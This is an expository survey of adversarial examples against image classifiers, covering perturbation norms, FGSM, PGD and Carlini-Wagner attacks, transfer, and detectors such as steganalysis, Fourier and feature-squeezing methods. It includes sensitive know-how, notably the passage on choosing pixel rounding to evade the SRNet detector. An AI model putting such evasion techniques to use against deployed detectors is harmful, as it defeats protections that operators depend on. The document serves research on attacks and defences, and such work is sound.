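# Small adversarial perturbations: how detectable they are, what they cost to make, and what an adaptive gray-box attacker changes

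## Adversarial examples, distortion, and the two halves of the argument

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject is about image classifiers, which take in a picture as a long list of numbers and return a label, and much of it deals with alterations too small for a person to notice. In the field's standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern that looks like colored static, so faint that a person still sees the same panda, and GoogLeNet labeled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

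The static moves every value in the picture by the same amount, 0.007 on the network's internal scale, up where a higher value would increase the network's error and down where a lower one would. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for why such a small change is enough starts with a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ values by a weight and adding up the products. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of values, so in a large image it can be big even though each value moves by only $\epsilon$. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

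Random noise mostly cancels itself out, so it lowers accuracy much less than adversarial changes of the same size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", had already shown this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought it to zero.

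Deep networks are still vulnerable to small perturbations. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, described robustness to them as largely unsolved, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still took this vulnerability as its starting point.

### Measuring the change

Researchers measure distortion, the size of the change made to an input, with a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, named L0, L2 and L-infinity as three widely used norms. L1 belongs to the same family. The table shows the distortion under each norm when an attacker changes every value in a color image by 8/255, a common limit, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

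| Norm | What it measures | 32×32 image (3,072 values) | 224×224 image (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The L2 figures come from $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.0314 \times 55.4$ for the small image and $0.0314 \times 388$ for the large one. An L2 distortion of 2 is therefore large for the small image but very small for the large one. Changes with the same L2 distortion can also look different. Turning one black pixel white in the 32×32 image changes three color values by 1 each, for an L2 distortion of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. This is almost the same distortion as the faint change to the whole picture, but it leaves a visible dot.

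Papers also measure distortion differently. Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square distortion, which is L2 divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Carlini and Wagner counted pixels for L0, while others count color values.

The image format also sets a minimum size for a perturbation. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so it cannot record a change smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later post for a general audience, that the panda's alteration existed only in the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and was too small to change the published 8-bit picture. An attacker who had to upload an ordinary image file could not have used it. Carlini and Wagner, however, rounded their results to whole pixel values, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could still force any label they chose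 by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest distortion the attacker may use. The minimum distortion is the smallest change that makes a given model misclassify a given input. Both depend on the norm used to measure distortion.

### Two ways to pose the attack

An attacker can fix the budget and make the model as wrong as possible, or insist on a wrong answer and make the change as small as possible. With a fixed budget the problem is

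$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change, $\theta$ the model's trained parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The panda came from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every value in the image, the direction that raises the loss, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget (the operation $\Pi$):

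$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The loss leveled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly, without outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients fail to find.

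Nothing in the fixed-budget problem rewards a change smaller than $\epsilon$. The alternative makes smallness the goal. Szegedy and colleagues posed it that way from the start, looking for the change with the least L2 norm that produces a chosen wrong label, and *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced another attack, defined an adversarial perturbation as the minimal change that alters the label. Finding the exact minimum is hard. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack approximates it by solving

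$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right),$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $Z$ holds the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the search weighs misclassification against distortion. If $c$ is too low, the search barely changes the input and the label stays correct. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always worked but added more distortion than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that succeeds. When they compared versions of $f$, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each round, whereas fast gradient sign takes a single step.

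The confidence margin $\kappa$ controls how far past the decision boundary the result lands. The function $f$ falls until the target's logit leads every other logit by $\kappa$, then stays constant. At $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling at the boundary, so the result is only just misclassified. At $\kappa = 20$, the target's logit must lead by 20, which takes a larger change to the image. People who call an attack "strong" may mean that it changes the image very little or that it gets the image misclassified by a wide margin.

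The choice of formulation affects distortion less than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 color photographs in ten classes, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest L-infinity distortion with which each method could produce a randomly chosen wrong label. Their own attack succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 0.013, and a multi-step version of fast gradient sign did the same with 0.014. The one-step version succeeded on only 51% of images, with an average of 0.029.

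### Transfer

All these methods use gradients, which an attacker cannot compute without the model's parameters. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. As Goodfellow described it, an attacker with no access to a system can train their own model (a surrogate) for the same task, make adversarial examples on it, and use them against the system.

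Adversarial examples made for one model often fail to transfer to another. When Szegedy and colleagues made minimally distorted digits for one small neural network, a slightly larger network misread only 6.6% of them. The larger network misread 47% of digits made for a heavily constrained linear classifier, but those digits had more than twice the distortion. Because the source model and the distortion both changed, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

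Carlini and Wagner tested how the margin $\kappa$ affects transfer. They trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data, generated adversarial examples against one and tested them on the other. The success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. Against a model trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to block attacks, full transfer required $\kappa = 40$. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has a reason to use much more than the minimum distortion.

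### What "detected" and "cost" can mean

According to a common argument, limiting an attacker to small changes makes the result harder to detect but also makes it take more effort to produce. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) makes both points in one remark about $\epsilon$: a larger value makes misclassification more likely and makes the change easier for a human to detect. Both points are plausible, but "detect" and "produce" cover several different things.

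Whether a person detects a perturbation depends on what they can see, usually without the original picture for comparison. A single-input detector is software that judges one input at a time as natural or adversarial. It may detect statistical traces that no person would notice, yet miss a change that is obvious to people. A query monitor, which papers call stateful detection, compares a user's successive inputs for runs of near-duplicates, which reveal an attack in progress however close each image is to the original photograph. If the attacker does all the work on a surrogate model and submits one finished image, the monitor has nothing to compare.

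Two rates describe a single-input detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each input a score, and the defender picks the threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold raises both rates. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

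A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless, because AUC also counts performance at thresholds that produce too many false positives to use. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector catches 90% of those at a false positive rate of 1%. In a million inputs, it flags 90 adversarial ones and 9,999 clean ones.

The effort needed to make adversarial examples also varies by attack, and attack papers mostly report it as computation. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) found fast gradient sign much faster than Szegedy and colleagues' original optimizer, but less reliable and generally more distorting. Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L-infinity attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. This is not much of a barrier, because no attack they tested took more than a few minutes per image.

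Other difficulties can matter more to an attacker. One who cannot compute gradients may need many queries, meaning inputs submitted just to read the system's answers. Some are flagged queries, whose content the system recognizes as bad, and those may trigger a sanction. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a social media site might ban someone at the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture. They also listed the expertise that a subtle attack requires and the risk that it fails to transfer to the deployed system. An attacker can reduce some of these difficulties by accepting others. For example, using a surrogate cuts queries to almost none, but the attacker has to train a model and more attempts fail.

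### Where the small-perturbation rule came from

The convention began outside security, when Szegedy and colleagues asked whether neural networks are smooth, meaning that an image very close to a correctly classified one gets the same label. Tiny changes suited that question because they do not alter what an image shows, so the correct label is already known. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity limit in particular by arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond when the change to every pixel is smaller than the precision of the sensor or file format. Mądry and colleagues generalized the limit to a set of allowed changes, chosen to capture perceptual similarity. They used L-infinity and left better notions of similarity to future research.

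By 2018 the limit on perturbation size had become standard. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers, most of them about defenses, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may alter it by at most $\epsilon$ in some norm. Goodfellow was a coauthor, and the paper describes his own 2014 version of this setup as a toy problem chosen because it was easy to evaluate.

They object that real attackers don't have to follow this rule. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that no human could distinguish from the original, and found none. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture because their viewers tolerate it. A spammer composes an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker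 can even submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which works against any model with a nonzero error rate.

The norms also match human vision poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a huge change in any of these norms.

Gilmer and colleagues supported this with an experiment on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which had then withstood every published attack within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background around the digits, with no limit on the size of the changes, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, finding an error in a median of six queries without access to the model's parameters or training data.

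This is a strong objection to the idea that attackers must keep their changes small, but a weaker one to the idea that small changes can help them. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny, or may work for longer before anyone catches it. But an attacker who cannot make an indistinguishable change can still make a larger one, or start from a different image.

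## Why a smaller perturbation leaves less for a detector to find

A single-input detector sees an image without the original, so it cannot measure the distortion and can only judge whether the image resembles natural inputs more than adversarial ones. Every detector does badly when the two kinds of input are nearly alike, and an inequality quantifies this.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of natural inputs and $Q$ the distribution of the inputs an attacker submits. A detector amounts to a set $A$ of inputs that it flags, so its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap that any set can produce:

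$$Q(A)-P(A)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_S |Q(S)-P(S)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

The best set of inputs to flag contains exactly those that are more likely under $Q$ than under $P$. Adding any other input would raise the false positive rate by at least as much as the detection rate. A detector that makes random choices averages over sets of flagged inputs, so the bound covers it too. If the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false positive rate catches at most 15% of adversarial inputs. More training data or computing power can bring a detector closer to this limit but cannot raise it.

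A Gaussian example shows how the limit depends on distortion. Suppose natural inputs vary around a known average $\mu$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value. The attacker always adds the same pattern $\delta$, which the defender knows, and its L2 size is $d$ times $\sigma$. The best test measures how far the input has moved in the direction of $\delta$:

$$s=\frac{\delta\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sigma\,\|\delta\|_2}.$$

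For natural inputs, $s$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attack moves the mean to $d$. A 5% false positive rate puts the threshold at 1.645, so the detection rate is $\Phi(d-1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Shift $d$ | Total variation distance | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
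| 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 26% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 91% | 75% |

$d$ measures the whole change, so tiny changes to many values add up. If the attacker moves each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 color image by a hundredth of the noise level, $d$ is 3.9 and the defender catches 99% of the attacks.

Real defenders have a harder job because the pattern $\delta$ differs from image to image. A defender who doesn't know $\delta$ could measure the total squared deviation from $\mu$ instead, but would need a $d$ of about 23 to reach the 26% detection rate that knowing $\delta$ gives at $d=1$. Real defenders don't know $\mu$ either, because that would mean having the unaltered picture. Detection therefore depends on how well the detector can predict a picture's values from the picture itself.

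### When a tiny change is easy to detect

The Gaussian example assumes equal noise in every direction. If natural inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

$$d^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

A small norm makes detection hard only if natural inputs vary by a similar amount in the same direction. Where they hardly vary, a small $\delta$ gives a large $d$. Suppose a camera always writes a zero as the lowest bit of every value, and an attacker changes one value from 100 to 101. The distortion is 1/255 in L1, L2 and L-infinity, which is too small to see. But a program that checks the lowest bits would detect it every time with no false positives, because the total variation distance between clean and altered images is 1.

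Large distortions can also be hard to detect. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that people never notice noise that is small enough, but that slight rotations and shifts can also fool classifiers and escape human notice, despite their large distortion. Software without the original image has similar trouble detecting a shift, since a slightly different camera position would have produced almost the same picture.

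### The parallel with hidden messages

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, often by changing pixel values by one step, and steganalysis detects such messages. Like a detector of adversarial examples, a steganalyst looks for faint changes without having the original. In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) quoted Goodfellow and colleagues' description of adversarial attacks as a kind of "accidental steganography" and applied steganalysis tools to them.

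These tools work because neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. They predict each pixel from its neighbors and keep only the error. This removes most of the picture's content, so a change of one brightness step only has to stand out against small prediction errors. Liu and colleagues used two feature sets. One has 686 numbers describing how differences between adjacent pixels follow one another in eight directions, and the other has 34,671 numbers computed with 45 different pixel predictors. They also used the classifier's gradients to estimate which pixels an attack was most likely to change, and gave those pixels more weight.

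In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) tested a simple filter that predicts each pixel of an MNIST digit from its eight neighbors and averages the errors. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 natural training images, and the filter never flagged a natural image in their tests. They then ran projected gradient descent at L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, without taking the filter into account. For attacks on an ordinary network, the filter caught none at a budget of 0.05, 53% at 0.10, 98% at 0.15 and all of them at 0.20.

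The filter caught only 1% of attacks on a network trained on adversarial examples at a budget of 0.20, and it needed a budget of 0.45 to reach 98%. Schöttle and colleagues' first tests suggested that these attacks change more pixels in a uniform way, so that each pixel still fits its neighbors. Detection rose with the budget for both networks, but attacks with the same budget left very different traces. The adversarially trained network resisted small changes and the filter caught large ones, so together they kept accuracy at 96% or more at every budget. MNIST is a favorable case for the filter, though, because most of each image is black background, where unaltered images hardly vary.

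Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, ran a harder test on 224×224 ImageNet photographs. They trained SRNet, a neural network for steganalysis, on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, and set its false positive rate at 5%. SRNet detected 93.5% of new images made by that method. It also detected 93.3% of images made by projected gradient descent, although these had less than a third of the distortion (an L2 of 84 against 286, measured in brightness steps). An L2 of 84 is equivalent to changing about 7,000 of an image's 150,528 values by one step each. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the good results that Liu and colleagues had reported with the 34,671 features. They suggested that their attacks were finer, or that rounding to whole pixel values explained the difference.

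An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, which the attacker has to round up or down. They then took the attacker's role and chose the rounding that would be hardest to detect. One of their cost functions adds $\ell_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ for changing pixel $i$ by $\ell_i$ steps, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the prediction error around that pixel. The sum over the image is $d^2$ from the Gaussian example, with a separate noise level for every pixel. Minimizing it favors changes in textures such as grass over changes in smooth areas such as sky.

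| Rounding method, applied to projected gradient descent | Average L2 distortion | Attack success | SRNet detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distortion | 84 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Gaussian cost | 114 | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| Gaussian cost, neighboring changes coordinated | 232 | 88.2% | 20.7% |

The last method also favors changing a pixel in the same direction as its neighbors, including across color channels. It nearly tripled the distortion and cut detection from 93.3% to 20.7%, with no loss of attack success. Bonnet and colleagues report that the changes remained invisible to people. The Gaussian cost alone, which treats pixels as independent, reduced detection much less. This suggests that SRNet relied mainly on relations between neighboring pixels. The researchers had not retrained SRNet on images made this way, and retraining might restore some of the lost detection.

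### Detection at different budgets

With the attack method held fixed, people notice perturbations more often when the budget is larger. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and asked each to judge whether 50 bird images had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked with L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the faintest changes, but they spotted a majority at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

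These participants had advantages over a person glancing at an uploaded picture. They knew some images were perturbed, had seen labeled examples, and saw several versions of the same bird.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduced an attack on models that take both images and text, participants also knew what to look for, but they flagged only 27.4% of attacked images at a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255 and 42% at 16. A second trial compared four attacks at a budget of 16. Participants saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 images were adversarial, so these figures only rank the attacks, but they show that visibility can differ widely at the same budget.

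Smaller trials show the same upward trend, with some noise. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), groups of 11 workers voted on whether faces had been altered. Against one attack, the majority was right 47% of the time at a perturbation budget of 10, 64% at 16, 60% at 20 and 68% at 25. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) tested perturbations that targeted sites in a visual area of the brain. For the faintest of these, people were right 51% of the time, and chance was 50%.

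Software can look for traces that people miss. In *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Corbino (2026) measured the ratio of an image's gradient energy (the summed squares of the differences between nearby pixels) to the summed squares of its pixel values. Photographs have most of their gradient energy at edges, whereas attacks tend to spread fine noise over the whole picture. On one photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255, the fast gradient sign method raised the ratio to 4.1–5.0 times its original value and projected gradient descent raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth ripple with the same L-infinity distortion left the ratio within 1% of the original, so the detector responds to how fine the pattern is and hardly at all to its amplitude alone.

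Corbino tested no budget below 16/255, but the effect of a smaller one can be estimated roughly. If the noise keeps its shape and doesn't line up with the picture's own edges, the energy it adds grows with the square of the budget. At 4/255, a quarter of the tested budget, the added energy falls to a sixteenth. The fast gradient sign method would then raise the ratio by about 19–25%, and projected gradient descent by 6–8%. A photograph of gravel has far more fine detail than one of a clear sky, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging ordinary textured photographs would probably miss increases this small. This can't be checked against a false positive rate, because there was only one test picture.

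Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, did vary the budget, with a detector that works on a similar principle. It applies a Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and passes the result to a trained classifier. One version transforms the image, and the other transforms the internal features that the attacked network computes from it. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate. The false positive rates are calculated from the published miss rates and F1 scores (a measure that combines misses and false alarms), assuming equal numbers of natural and adversarial test images.

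| Budget | CIFAR-10, image only | ImageNet at 32×32, image only | ImageNet at 32×32, internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% / 8% | 89% / 34% | 99.7% / 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 99.7% / 16% | 73% / 50% | 99.7% / 4% |
| 2/255 | 90% / 28% | 54% / 41% | 96% / 8% |
| 1/255 | 74% / 38% | 51% / 52% | 94% / 16% |

On the small ImageNet pictures, the image-only detector did no better than guessing at 1/255. The attack lost almost no effectiveness at this size and still fooled the undefended network 99.7% of the time. But the version of the detector with internal features caught 94% of the same attacks. The network computes those features from the image alone, so the pixels contained evidence that the image-only detector failed to use. The detection rate with internal features was 77 points higher than the false positive rate, so the total variation distance was at least about 0.77, even at this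 budget.

A stronger detector may catch an attack that a weak one misses. Both versions of the Fourier detector performed mostly near chance on DeepFool and on Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which look for minimal changes. SRNet, tested on larger images and a different classifier, caught 94.5% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack at a 5% false positive rate.

Attacks were also easier to detect in larger images, as the Gaussian example would suggest. At 8/255, the image-only detector missed 11% of attacks on 32×32 ImageNet pictures, 4% at 64×64 and under 1% at 128×128, with false positive rates between 33% and 39%. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmark budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because such simple detectors catch attacks that use it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated this criticism.

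Later comparisons mostly show the same trend. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024), five detectors performed very well against projected gradient descent from 8/255 upward, but their results differed more from one another at smaller budgets. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 at increasing L1 budgets. Its AUC against one variant of the attack was 0.66 at a budget of 5, 0.63 at 10, 0.87 at 20 and 0.99 at 40. To catch 95% of attacks, it had to flag 83.5% of natural images at the smallest budget but only 1% at the largest. The trend has exceptions, such as the dip at 10, and detectors that look for instability in the classifier's prediction can even do better on barely adversarial inputs.

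### Robust detection and robust classification

All of these tests used attacks that the researchers chose in advance. But an attacker allowed 8/255 can use only 1/255, or use the full 8/255 for changes that resemble natural variation. Because a larger budget still permits everything a smaller one does, raising it can make a particular attack easier to detect but cannot make the defender's worst case easier.

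Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved how this worst case relates to ordinary classification. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a natural input $x$ with correct label $y$ if it answers $y$ on $x$ and either answers $y$ or rejects on every other input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. A classifier that cannot reject is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it answers $y$ on every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

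Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector robust at $\epsilon$ can build a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for some $x'$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$. If there is none, return a random label.

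To see why this works, take a natural input $x$ on which the detector is robust at $\epsilon$, and any $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector labels $\hat x$, the label is $y$, because $\hat x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, since $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return some other $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

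$$\text{dist}(x,x')\le \text{dist}(x,\hat x)+\text{dist}(\hat x,x')\le \epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon,$$

so the detector must either reject $x'$ or label it $y$. It accepted $x'$, so the label is $y$. The new classifier is thus right wherever the detector was robust.

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. The detector rejects $\hat x$ if any input within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label from $\hat x$, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. If the classifier is robust on $x$, every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ gets the label $y$, so the detector accepts $x$ and labels it correctly. Now suppose $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the classifier gets it wrong. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. Its label is therefore $y$, which differs from the label of $\hat x$, so the detector rejects $\hat x$.

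This step needs a halfway point, which always exists under L1, L2 and L-infinity, but not under L0 when the number of changed values is odd. The converse also has a drawback, because the detector rejects natural inputs that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

Tramèr compared the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

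### Checking published detectors

The theorem gives a way to test whether a claim about detection is plausible. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy implied by the results reported for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted the false positive rate, the miss rate and the ordinary classification error from 100%, which can only underestimate the implied accuracy. Tramèr then compared each estimate with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance.

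Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. In 2019, Miller and colleagues claimed that their detector achieved at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the most robust known classifier reached 30%. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues claimed at least 74% robust accuracy for their detector on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9. That distance is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with a genuine example of another.

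Such a claim could still be true, but the paper would then also contain an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. Tramèr found that limited testing was a more likely explanation. Most papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and researchers later broke several of these detectors with adaptive attacks.

Proven robustness results fit the theorem closely. The best provably robust classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a provably robust detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

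The theorem does not rule out useful detectors, partly because the classifier it constructs has to search a whole region around each input, which is intractable for a neural network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist without a fast robust classifier. Tramèr replied that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust, and that the main obstacle seems to be lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fails on new ones, and the theorem's construction needs no more data than the detector did. This argument depends on the current state of the field, and a method that used heavy computation to gain robustness would undermine it.

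The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not satisfy it. A defender may also see more than one input at a time. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) studied systems that can reject inputs and see the whole set of unlabeled test inputs before answering.

A detector is robust on an input if no perturbation within the budget defeats it, whether or not an attacker could find one. This definition matters for security because a detector that isn't robust in this sense may still stop attackers who don't know its parameters, if its weak points are hard to find without them.

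## Why barely adversarial inputs can be easier to detect

Detectors that test how easily the classifier's answer changes often find the smallest perturbations easiest to catch. An attack that minimizes distortion stops as soon as the label changes, so its result lies just past the decision boundary. A little noise, blurring or compression can push it back across, while most natural images keep their label under the same treatment. Smaller changes do leave fewer traces for pixel filters and steganalysis tools to detect.

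Suppose the boundary is flat and an input lies at an L2 distance $m$ from it. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value moves the input toward or away from the boundary with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the label flips with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$. That is 50% for an input on the boundary, 16% at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.1% at $3\sigma$. If a natural image lies at distance $D$, an attacker can change its label with a distortion just over $D$, but noise will often change it back. To make the new label as stable as the original, the attacker must move the image another $D$ past the boundary, which doubles the distortion.

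The detector in Tramèr's 2022 proof is an idealized version of this test that checks every nearby input, while practical detectors can try only a few.

### Feature squeezing, step by step

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed one of the best-known detectors of this kind, feature squeezing, in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the input and record the probability it gives each class.
2. Make simplified copies of the input, for example with fewer color levels or with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighborhood, and run the classifier on each copy.
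3. For each copy, add up the absolute changes in probability over all classes, and keep the largest total.
4. Flag the input if that total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a two-class classifier assigns probabilities of 95% and 5% to a natural photograph, and 93% and 7% to its simplified copy. The total change is 0.04. A barely adversarial image might get 55% for the wrong class and 45% for the right one. If simplification changes these to 20% and 80%, the total change is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.3 separates the two images.

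Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested feature squeezing on ImageNet against an unaware attacker, who attacks the classifier without accounting for any detector. At a 5% false positive rate, feature squeezing detected 66.9% of projected gradient descent attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, and 57.2% with a budget of 0.1. For a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same increase in budget reduced detection from 30.4% to 1.4%. This attack maximizes the wrong class's lead, and Yu and colleagues noted that it moves images much farther past the decision boundary. A larger budget lets it do so, although a budget of 0.1 often leaves visible distortion.

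### Counting the steps of a second attack

Random noise can miss a boundary that is close in one particular direction. A more sensitive test, used by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *Attack as Defense*, is to attack the input again and measure how hard that is. They reasoned that natural images lie well inside their class because training repeatedly lowers the error on examples of each class, while attackers look for small changes and don't try to make the result stable.

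They first checked this with CLEVER, an existing method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter a label. The estimate averaged 3.56 for natural MNIST digits, 0.11 for digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and 0.0004 for those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.39, 0.27 and 0.0005, in the same order. The fast gradient sign method takes one step and doesn't look for a minimal change, so its CIFAR-10 images were almost as stable as natural ones.

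CLEVER took about 450 seconds per MNIST image in its most informative mode, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a step count. Their detector runs a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method on the input until the label changes, and flags the input if this takes too few steps. On MNIST, adversarial digits needed 16 steps on average and natural ones 148. With a threshold of 122 steps, the detector caught 99.8% of adversarial digits and wrongly flagged at most 10.3% of natural ones. The margin was much narrower on ImageNet, where adversarial images needed one step on average and natural ones four. With a threshold of two steps, the detector still caught 95.2% of adversarial images, with 10.4% false positives.

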